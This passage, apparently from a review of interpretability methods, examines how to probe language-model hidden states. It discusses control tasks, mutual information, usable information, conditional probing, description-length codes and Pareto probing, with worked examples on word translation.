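4. Shuffle within the groups, fit again, and subtract the test accuracy from the real one.
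5. Repeat step 2 with a randomly initialised copy of the model.

The copy in step 5 mainly tests whether spelling helps the probe. If each word is a single token with its own random vector, the probe should score at chance on new words. But if a tokenizer splits "nationality" and "nationalité" into several tokens and the first token is the same, even random weights will give the two words similar vectors.

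*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), which studies whether probes can detect if a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, adds two precautions. The first is a classifier that uses only surface features of the text, since the questions used in training may differ from the others in topic or style. A translation study could likewise check how many words can be matched by spelling alone. The second is to refit the probe after every shuffle when testing whether a result is due to chance. In simulations with no effect to find, keeping the fitted probe fixed gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for refitting. Linear maps can be fitted with a formula, so hundreds of refits take little compute.

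These controls can rule out memorised pairs and simple shortcuts, but they can't rule out that the map learned a real correspondence from its own training data. Zhou and colleagues' rotations between separately trained models learned a correspondence in this way.

### What recent studies do

Some recent work uses linear probes because a stronger probe might learn the task by itself, but doesn't measure whether this happens. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) had models read descriptions of someone turning left or right in a room, and trained linear probes to predict which way the person was facing. They argue that a non-linear probe might solve the task independently. They also tried non-linear probes, which were more accurate but showed the same differences between models and layers. They report no control task, though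 one would help here. Each turn has two possible directions and five possible angles, so there are only 10 possible first turns and 100 possible pairs of turns. The same turns and pairs must recur constantly in the training and test sets, and even a linear probe might memorise many of them. Training the probe on a control task, in which each sequence of turns is given a random final direction, would show how many it can memorise.

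In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) leave out the control for a better reason. They trained linear probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, and kept all the prompts for a given word on the same side of the train-test split. They argue that this already prevents memorising, which is true for individual words. But a probe could still use word length, because longer words tend to contain more of any letter. Shuffling the counts among words of the same length would measure how much this helps the probe.

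The opposite mistake is to run a control that no probe could fail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends control tasks, simple probes and comparisons with random representations. But it describes a control task as random labels on inputs, without requiring every occurrence of a word to get the same label. If each occurrence has its own random label, no probe can predict the labels in new sentences, so a probe that can memorise a lot looks as selective as one that can't.

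*Refit the Probe* (2026) comes close to this. It studies networks trained on artificial tasks such as parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Its control shuffles the labels between whole sequences. Control accuracy on parity stays between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reach almost 100%. This is good evidence against leaks and position-based shortcuts, but it is little evidence about the probe's capacity, because a much larger probe trained on the shuffled labels should also score about 50% on new sequences.

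Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran a shuffled-label control on word-pair tasks, including English–Spanish translation, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was a network with 1,024 hidden units, and its output counted as correct if the answer was among its top ten predictions. Of the 591 probes that got at least 95% on their training set, 426 scored below 10% on test items. The test scores alone reveal this failure, although Nadaf presents it as the kind that control tasks are meant to detect.

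The control did matter where many words share an answer. When the probe had to give the typical colour of an object, it scored 82.4% with the real colours and 88.2% with shuffled ones on one version of Llama-3.1-8B. The probe had ten guesses, enough to cover most of the common colours, so counting only the top answer would have been a fairer test. The probe's result doesn't show that the models lack the information, since in some of them the output layer, applied directly to the hidden states, put the right colour in its top ten for up to 73% of objects. The English–Spanish test set had only about ten words, each in eight sentences, so one more word translated correctly would raise the score by about ten points.

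## The argument for using the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues prefer the most accurate probe because they define what a vector encodes about a property as the mutual information between the two. This is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property, however hard it is to calculate the property from the vector. But the definition also implies that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the model.

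### From cross-entropy to information

Let T be the property, such as a word's part of speech, and R the vector. Entropy measures the uncertainty about T in bits:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the possible values of T. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know the vector, and the mutual information is the difference:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

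Nobody knows the true probabilities p(t|r), so nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly. A probe supplies probabilities of its own, q(t|r). Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t|r) over the correct labels, and it splits into two parts:

H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q)

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never below H(T|R), and

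I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

If the four exclusive-or points from earlier are equally likely, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. The linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives each label a probability of one half at every point. Its cross-entropy is therefore 1 bit, so the lower bound on the information the vectors contain about the label is 0 bits. The network with two hidden units can bring its cross-entropy as close to zero as we like, and the bound then approaches the true value of 1 bit.

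Every probe gives a valid lower bound, and the best probe gives the tightest one. Restricting the choice to linear probes can loosen this bound but never tighten it. The best probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy on unseen data, which isn't necessarily the largest. A large network can reach zero cross-entropy on its training data by memorising it, but that result doesn't give a valid bound. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with different sizes and settings, kept the one that did best on a validation set, and measured it on a separate test set.

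Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the vectors encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because learning the task from the vectors means finding p(t|r), the distribution of the property t given the vector r, and measuring how much information the vectors carry about the property requires the same distribution.

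### The vectors contain what the sentence contains

The data-processing inequality says that applying a function to some data can lose information about T but can't add any. Hidden states are a function of the sentence S, so they can't contain more information about T than the sentence does. Now suppose that different sentences always get different vectors. Then the sentence is also a function of the vectors, and the inequality applies in the other direction too:

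I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R) ≥ I(T;S)

If a network represents different sentences differently, its representation of a sentence must contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself does. Pimentel and colleagues prove this under the heading "You Know Nothing, BERT", and it holds however the network was trained. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far a sentence determines, for example, the parts of speech of its words. That is a fact about the language, so the result would be the same for every such model.

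The result requires different sentences to have different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, which makes collisions seem unlikely but doesn't rule them out. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) give a proof for decoder-only models, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They treat the distance between the last-token vectors of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which it isn't zero. Random initial weights therefore avoid collisions with probability one, and Nikolaou, Mencattini and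 colleagues show that training by gradient descent preserves this.

They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. Their algorithm recovered the exact text of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. It was given the hidden states at every position and tried candidate tokens one position at a time.

Their proof doesn't cover BERT, where tokens attend in both directions, and it treats the numbers in a vector as exact. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested Llama-3 and Qwen models with less precise numbers and found no collisions at full precision or after rounding to 8 bits, but a small number after rounding to 4 bits. So the assumption holds well enough in practice, and a probe's failure to find a property of the text hardly ever means that the information is gone.

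The inequality also means that hidden states cannot gain information from one layer to the next. Yet linear probes often do best in the middle layers. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) attributes this to the limited capacity of linear probes, which underestimate the mutual information by different amounts at different layers.

### Control functions

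Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and proposed control functions in place of control tasks. A control task keeps the vectors and randomises the labels. A control function keeps the labels and replaces each hidden state R with something simpler computed from it, c(R). In their main experiment, c identifies the word and looks up its fastText vector, which is the same in every sentence. They call the difference in information the gain:

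G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

The gain can't be negative, because of the data-processing inequality. It was estimated by training one probe on the hidden states and another on the fastText vectors, then subtracting the hidden-state probe's cross-entropy from the fastText probe's.

They did this for multilingual BERT in eleven languages: Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five languages, and the largest was 8.8%, in Korean. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, it was positive in all eleven, from 1.2% in Turkish to 12.2% in English. These percentages are shares of the total uncertainty, H(T). The English gain is 0.55 bits and the fastText probe extracts 3.48 bits, so the increase over fastText is about 16%, although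 Pimentel and colleagues describe it as 12%.

The negative estimates for six languages come from the probes. The estimated gain equals the true gain plus the fastText probe's divergence from the true probabilities, minus the BERT probe's divergence. If the BERT probe fits much worse than the fastText probe, the estimate falls below zero. Each probe gives only a bound, so the difference between the two is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the gain.

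This table gives the remaining uncertainty about parts of speech, in bits, for four of the languages. The trained vectors started random and were adjusted along with the probe, while the fixed ones kept their random values.

| Language | Total uncertainty | Multilingual BERT | fastText | Trained word vectors | Fixed random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
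| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

In Turkish, the fastText probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. A BERT hidden state identifies its word and therefore the word's fastText vector, so the true uncertainty given the hidden states can't be more than 0.23 bits, apart from sampling error. The best of 50 BERT probes left 0.36 bits, so it missed at least 0.13 bits of the information in the hidden states.

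The last three columns are harder to reconcile with the theory. All three sets give every word its own vector, so they contain the same information about parts of speech, and the true gain over each is the same. But the estimated gain in English ranges from 0.16 bits over fastText to about 0.5 over the fixed random vectors. That difference comes entirely from how well a probe can learn from a limited number of examples. With random vectors, for instance, a probe can only guess at words it hasn't seen in training. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend that future work define ease of extraction rigorously, but they don't attempt it themselves.

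### Ten bits for any set of vectors

The same problem is clearer with a dictionary. Suppose 1,024 equally likely English words each have a different French equivalent. Before we see a vector, our uncertainty about the French word is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If every English word has its own vector, the vector identifies the English word, which determines the French one. No uncertainty remains, so the vectors carry all 10 bits.

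If 1,024 equally likely English words each have a different French translation, multilingual BERT's vectors have 10 bits of mutual information with the translations. So do the words' numbers in the vocabulary list and vectors drawn at random. The strongest probe for the random vectors is a table with 1,024 entries, which makes no mistakes. Mutual information drops below 10 bits only when words share a vector. If the English words shared vectors in pairs, each vector would leave two equally likely French words, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the mutual information would be 9 bits.

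Mutual information therefore doesn't distinguish a multilingual model from a random lookup table. It also doesn't account for the template's advantage over the shift method, because both methods start from vectors that identify the English word and so carry all the available information about its translation. If "parallel information" meant mutual information, one would know the total before running the model.

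A related problem affects causal abstraction, a method for matching a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm and testing the match by intervening on the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network can be matched perfectly to every algorithm if any non-linear matching function is allowed. One of these assumptions is again that different inputs get different vectors. In experiments, non-linear matches reached over 80% accuracy even in randomly initialised models.

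### Is the dichotomy false?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's question by rearranging the formula for cross-entropy:

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

The first term doesn't depend on the vectors or the probe, so a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information or from a low divergence. Zhu and Rudzicz take high mutual information to mean that the vectors are rich in information, and a low divergence to mean that the probe has learned the task.

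The algebra is right, but it doesn't help answer the original question. A low divergence only means that the probe has found the true relation between vectors and labels. The mutual information is fixed for a given set of vectors, so Pimentel and colleagues want a probe with low divergence. If all models keep sentences distinct, they all have the same mutual information. Any difference between two models' cross-entropies then comes from the divergence, and measures only how easily the probes can learn from each model's vectors.

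Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways of choosing a probe. In both cases, the researcher subtracts the cross-entropy on the real task from the cross-entropy on the control. They show that the error in each result is the difference between two divergences, one for the real task and one for the control. If the controls are perfectly random, the two errors differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe.

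"Perfectly random" control labels must be independent of the vectors, so that a probe can learn nothing except how common each label is. Hewitt and Liang's labels don't meet this condition, because a probe can memorise each word's tag, and some probes do this much better than others. The divergence on their control task therefore varies from probe to probe, and the proof of equivalence doesn't apply to it.

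The experiments don't show equivalence either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They describe the criteria as highly correlated because these figures are about as high as the correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy under a single type of control, but those were only 0.06 to 0.18. The results suggest that picking a probe by selectivity will usually give a different one from picking by gain, and that the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy matters just as much.

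### Information for a learner with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revise the definition itself. Mutual information describes what someone could extract who already knew the true probabilities. They consider a learner who has seen only a set d of labelled examples, and define the Bayesian mutual information as

I_θ(R→T | d) = H_θ(T | d) − H_θ(T | R, d)

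Both terms are cross-entropies, averaged over the true distribution. The first measures the learner's predictions without the vector, and the second measures its predictions with the vector. Pimentel and Cotterell choose the learner's starting beliefs so that the value is zero before the learner has seen any data. As the learner sees more data, the value approaches the ordinary mutual information if the learner's possible beliefs include the true relation.

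Suppose a learner is given the list of French words in the 1,024-word dictionary and 512 of the translation pairs. If the vectors are random, it can translate those 512 English words, but for each of the others it can only rule out the French words already taken. That leaves 512 candidates, or 9 bits of uncertainty. The average over the whole dictionary is 4.5 bits per word, so the learner has extracted 5.5 of the 10 bits. Suppose instead that a single rotation in 300 dimensions turns every English vector into its French equivalent, and that the learner is restricted to rotations. The 512 pairs are generally enough to determine the rotation, so no uncertainty remains and the learner extracts all 10 bits.

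| Vectors | Mutual information | Extracted after 512 pairs | Extracted after all 1,024 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 bits | 5.5 bits | 10 bits |
| Related by a rotation | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |

Replacing each random vector with the structured vector for the same word is a form of data processing, yet it adds 4.5 bits for this learner, which the data-processing inequality would rule out. Pimentel and Cotterell see this as an advantage of their measure, because a language model is useful precisely for turning text into something easier to learn from.

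The measure can also be negative. In one of their examples, a learner starts out believing that two unrelated variables tend to match. With two fair coins, the learner gives the second coin a probability of 2/3 of landing like the first. Seeing the first coin raises the learner's cross-entropy from 1 bit to about 1.085, so the measure is about −0.085 bits.

Experiments also produced negative values. Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on amounts of data ranging from one example to a full collection of annotated sentences in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. With very few examples, the probes predicted English dependency labels worse with vectors from BERT and two similar models than with no vectors at all, while fastText vectors helped. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to the learner overfitting when the vectors have many dimensions and its prior assumptions are weak. They also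 approximated the learner with a single best-fitting network. A true Bayesian learner averages over all the networks that fit, so it would probably have overfitted less.

For parts of speech in English, random vectors did much worse than fastText with few examples and slowly caught up as the examples increased, as expected of two sets of vectors with the same mutual information. The whole learning curve is therefore more informative than its end point, but it still depends on the learner. A learner that didn't consider rotations might do no better with the structured vectors in the dictionary example than with the random ones.

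Other researchers took the data-processing result as a reason to change the goal of probing. *Conditional probing* (2021) argues for measuring usable information instead of mutual information. Usable information counts only what a stated family of probes can extract. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, also accept that probing makes sense only with some constraint on the probe. They suggest taking the constraint from the model, so that a probe for what an attention head could extract has the form of an attention head. In English, such a probe extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about a sentence's grammatical structure from multilingual BERT, but much less from an untrained transformer. The 31.2 bits is a strongest-probe estimate, which they still use as the baseline for comparison.

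### Detecting a property or describing its format

The strongest probe is the right choice for someone who wants to know whether a property can be recovered at all. For example, a company that claims to have removed users' gender from its vectors has to worry about every classifier an attacker might train, linear or not.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) shows how easily a test of this kind can give the wrong result. The study develops a way to remove an attribute from vectors so that even non-linear classifiers can't recover it. In one trial, the researchers used a large network to remove the attribute in a single step. Probes with two hidden layers then did no better than chance, but a support-vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, also a non-linear classifier, still recovered the attribute with about 80% accuracy.

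The researchers then added a step to reduce the number of dimensions and trained the networks again. This time the networks did about as well as the support-vector machine. The reduced vectors are a function of the earlier ones, so they can't contain any information that the earlier ones lacked. The attribute must therefore have been present when the networks failed, and the researchers attribute the failure to difficulty in training. They report the highest accuracy from ten classifiers (three networks and seven support-vector machines). Pimentel and colleagues recommend this policy, and it suits the question here. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point that a probe's success is good evidence that information is present, but its failure is poor evidence that it is absent.

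A detector may even change the model. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares linear probes with "LoRA probes", which train small additions to the model's weights along with the classifier. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random invented name or fact above a random genuine one. On long texts from Llama models, it rose from about 0.85 with linear probes to 0.89 with LoRA probes. LoRA probes are therefore better at catching errors, but they can't be used to describe the original model, because the added weights change the hidden states that the classifier reads.

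The extra strength doesn't always help. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of score to compare linear probes with small networks in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the two never differed by more than 0.01. On one dataset every probe scored at least 0.997, which left almost no room for improvement, but on the hardest one the scores were only 0.904 to 0.925 and the network's largest advantage was still 0.01. The researchers infer that the signal is approximately linear. They needed the stronger probe's results to infer this, and a still stronger probe might extract more.

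## Measuring how easily information can be extracted

A message and its encrypted copy have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. Other measures distinguish them by limiting which probes a researcher may use, or by measuring how hard it is to find a good one. Each requires the researcher to make a choice that can't be settled from the data.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a family of probes, V, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about a property T that remains for this family, once it has the vector R, is the lowest average log-loss that its probes can approach:

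H_V(T|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(T|R)]

Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty that the vector brings:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

Here H_V(T) is the lowest loss without the vector. The family must include probes that ignore their input, such as a linear classifier whose weights are all zero. Otherwise, the lowest loss could be higher with the vector than without it, which would make the measure negative.

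If V contains every function, the best probe gives the true probabilities, and usable information equals mutual information. If V is a smaller family, usable information can be much lower. In the exclusive-or example, linear probes can use none of the 1 bit of mutual information unless the product of the two coordinates is added as a third coordinate, which lets them use all of it.

So processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) denies that it is one, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and usable information doesn't obey it.

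*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly non-linear encoding can have high mutual information and low usable information. The 2020 conclusion about multilingual BERT is probably best read as meaning that the vectors determine the translations but hold little information about them that is usable by a linear map.

This framework also applies to learned maps. Suppose each probe predicts a French vector from an English one, using a Gaussian distribution of fixed width centred on a linear function of the English vector. Xu and colleagues show that usable information is then R² times the total variance of the French vectors, where R² is the share of the variance that the best linear map explains. A lower squared error means more usable information, but not necessarily more correct translations. Zhou and colleagues' affine map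 had a lower squared error than the rotation but matched fewer sentences. Measuring usable information about the word itself requires a probe that gives each candidate word a probability.

Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an estimate of usable information from a sample can be from the true value. For linear maps with small weights, the limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. It is of little help with a dictionary, where testing on unseen words is more informative. For 2,000 pairs of vectors of length at most one, it guarantees with 95% probability that the error is at most about 0.77, but usable information can't exceed 0.5 in that setting.

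The measure's main weakness is that a result for one family may not hold for another. Xu and colleagues trained vectors to hide personal attributes, such as gender or age, from a classifier that averages the labels of nearby examples. In one case, a small neural network could still predict the attribute with an AUC of 0.857, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### What a layer adds to a baseline

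To measure what a hidden state adds to a word vector, a researcher can train a probe on each and subtract the word vector's score from the hidden state's. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues estimated the gain of multilingual BERT over fastText this way. But this method penalizes the hidden state for lacking information that the word vector has. For example, a hidden state might encode only the part of speech of ambiguous words such as "love". Because most words aren't ambiguous, it would score below the word vector, even though it encodes exactly what the word vector lacks.

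In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) avoid this by giving the baseline to both probes:

1. Join the baseline vector B to a vector of zeros and train a probe on the result.
2. Join B to the hidden state R and train another probe of the same kind.
3. Subtract the first probe's test performance from the second's.

If log-loss is the measure of performance, the difference estimates the usable information that R adds to B:

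I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B, R)

They applied linear probes to the two recurrent layers of ELMo, with its context-free word vectors as the baseline. The results are in bits.

| Property | Subtraction: first layer | Subtraction: second layer | Conditional: first layer | Conditional: second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, finer tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
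| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang had suggested that the first layer's lead in tagging might come from easier access to the word. The conditional results partly support them, since the lead falls from 0.04 bits to 0.02 for the coarse tags and to 0.01 for the finer ones but doesn't disappear. In RoBERTa, a later 12-layer relative of BERT, the part-of-speech information missing from the word vector lasts into deeper layers than subtraction suggests.

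Differences of 0.01 bits are too small to interpret. In theory, the conditional figure can't be lower than the subtraction figure, because the second probe could always ignore the baseline. But for sentiment at the first layer, the conditional figure is 0.17 and the subtraction figure is 0.18, so errors in training, sampling or rounding must be at least as large as some of the differences in the table.

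For translation, B could be the vector for "nose" in the embedding table, and R could be the word's hidden state at layer 8 in a fixed sentence. The table vector already identifies the word, so the hidden state adds no mutual information about its French equivalent. A positive result would therefore mean that the layers had rearranged the information into a form that a linear map can use. But the joined vector has 1,536 numbers, so an affine map could fit up to 1,537 training pairs exactly. The researcher would need a dictionary with more pairs than that.

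A linear conditional probe can also miss information that depends on both of its inputs. Suppose B holds one bit, R holds another, and the label is their exclusive-or. B and R together determine the label, but the probe would measure R as adding 0 bits to B.

### Codelength

Usable information is defined by the best probe in a family, no matter how many examples it takes to find that probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) also account for how hard the probe is to find. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, each label would take −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the probe gives that label. But Bob has no trained probe, so Alice's message needs extra bits to make up for that.

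In the online code, Bob trains the probe himself:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a probe design, a random seed and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels.
3. Both train the probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block.
4. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before each further block.

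Suppose Alice sends 1,000 yes/no labels, each marking whether a pair of words is a translation, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The pattern is clear in one set of vectors and obscure in another.

| Labels in block | Clear pattern: bits per label | Clear pattern: bits | Obscure pattern: bits per label | Obscure pattern: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
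| 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 600 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
| Total: 1,000 | | 270 | | 390 |

By the last block, the two probes are equally good. The labels for the obscure pattern still take 120 more bits to encode, because the probe needs more examples to find that pattern. Voita and Titov estimate the number of bits needed to describe the probe itself by subtracting the loss of a probe trained on all the data from the total code length. If that loss is 0.1 bits per label for both patterns, or 100 bits in total for each, the probe takes 170 bits for the clear pattern and 290 for the obscure one.

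The variational code sends the probe's weights explicitly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights θ, and training produces a second distribution, β, which reflects how precisely each weight has to be set. The codelength is

KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. Weights take few bits if they are likely under the prior or don't need to be precise. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours removing whole units, so training also shrinks the probe.

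They tested both codes on the real and random part-of-speech tags from Hewitt and Liang's ELMo experiment. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Codelengths are in thousands of bits.

| Vectors | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: random | Online code: real | Online code: random | Variational code: real | Variational code: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
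| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

With the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take far more bits to send. Random tags follow no pattern, so nothing Alice has sent helps Bob guess the tag of a new word. The sizes of the shrunken probes fit this explanation. With the first layer's vectors, training kept 55 units in one hidden layer and 35 in the other for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

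Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Eight were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. Accuracy was higher for the first layer than for the second with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% to 97.48%), while the codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart.

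They report that the two codes agree, which is mostly true. One exception is a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, which compared ELMo with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. For the second layer, the variational code was shorter for the random copy (54,300 bits against 56,800), while the online code was shorter for the trained model (55,000 against 65,000). The codes make different assumptions about which probes need few bits. The variational code depends on the prior, and the online code depends on how fast a particular training procedure learns. Hewitt and colleagues point out that both still need a family of probes.

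Codelength also depends on the number of labels, and *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that more data can reverse a ranking of representations. Its example uses parity. Suppose the label is whether a fixed subset of 100 random bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation holds a copy of the label that is wrong 11% of the time, and another holds the 100 bits. With the noisy copy, each label takes about 0.5 bits, however many labels there are. With the 100 bits, a learner that solves linear equations needs 1 bit for each of roughly the first 100 labels and almost nothing after that. The noisy copy therefore has the shorter code at 150 labels (75 bits against about 100) but the longer one at 300 (150 bits against about 100).

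Whitney and colleagues suggest setting a target loss and adding up only the loss above it. With a target of 0.1 bits, the translation example gives 170 bits for the clear pattern and 290 for the obscure one, and more labels at 0.1 bits each would not change either figure. They also suggest counting the examples needed to reach the target. With a target of 0.5 bits, the probe needs 100 labels for the clear pattern and 400 for the obscure one, given these block sizes. With a target of 0.1 bits, it needs 400 for either pattern, so the count doesn't distinguish them. These measures no longer depend on the amount of data, but the researcher has to choose a target.

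### Accuracy against complexity

Codelength combines a probe's errors and its complexity in one number. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) measures them separately, by training many probes on the same vectors and plotting the accuracy of each against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, over a fixed range of complexity, is the score for the vectors.

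They measure the complexity of a linear probe by the rank of its weight matrix or by the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For neural network probes, they shuffle the labels of individual tokens, train the same architecture on the shuffled labels, and record its accuracy on the training set, which shows how much it can memorise.

In part-of-speech tagging, simple word vectors unexpectedly beat multilingual BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute this to the task being too easy, since looking words up in the training data already gives the right tag for 86% of English words.

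The complexity scale may also partly explain this result. If we multiply every vector by ten and divide the probe's weights by ten, the predictions stay the same but the nuclear norm falls to a tenth. Comparing different kinds of vectors on this scale is therefore unfair unless the researcher first rescales them to a common size. Training also adjusted the word vectors in one of the winning sets along with the probe, which gave that set an advantage, and the nuclear norm doesn't count these extra parameters. Rank doesn't change when the vectors are rescaled, and it gave similar trends, but it doesn't count the extra parameters either.

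Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues then tried a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. These are the areas under the frontier, with memorised labels as the measure of complexity.

| Vectors | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
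| Random | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Multilingual BERT now leads in every language except Marathi. When two curves cross, one set of vectors is better for simple probes and the other for complex ones. A single area can hide this, so the paper recommends publishing the curves as well. It also calls measuring a probe's complexity "a very open problem".

### What would count as mostly non-linear

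These measures let us express the "most" in the 2020 conclusion in bits. Suppose a map gives a probability to each of 1,024 candidate French words. Guessing uniformly has a log-loss of 10 bits per word, so the map has extracted 10 bits minus its average log-loss on unseen words. The researcher then repeats the fit with increasingly large dictionaries. The figures below are invented, and the network's results are the same in both outcomes.

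| Training pairs | Network | Affine map, outcome A | Affine map, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

In outcome A, the affine map levels off at 2.5 bits while the network reaches 7.0. The affine map misses 64% of what the network extracts, so the information could fairly be called mostly non-linear. In outcome B, the affine map eventually extracts 93% as many bits as the network, so the information is mostly linear, but an affine map needs many examples to extract it. Researchers with only 500 pairs couldn't tell these outcomes apart.

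The researcher should also vary the capacity of the maps, but more capacity doesn't always mean less linear. A network with 16 hidden units has 25,360 free parameters, far fewer than the 590,592 of a full affine map. It makes more sense to compare maps of the same width k:

f(x) = xUV + b

g(x) = max(0, xU + c)V + b

In both maps, U reduces 768 numbers to k, and V turns those k numbers back into 768. The second map adds only the cut at zero and the k constants in c. If both maps improve about equally as k grows from 16 to 768, the translation depends on many directions, but a linear map can use them. If the linear map's performance levels off well below the second map's, and neither a larger k nor a larger dictionary closes the gap, the evidence favours a non-linear encoding.

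The answer would still depend on the network the researcher chose. A better network might extract 9 bits instead of 7, which would lower the affine map's share in outcome B from 93% to 72%. Codelength similarly depends on the prior. A rotation would take fewer bits to send under a prior centred on rotations than under one centred on zero. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues say that one can always "hack" the prior to favour certain probes.

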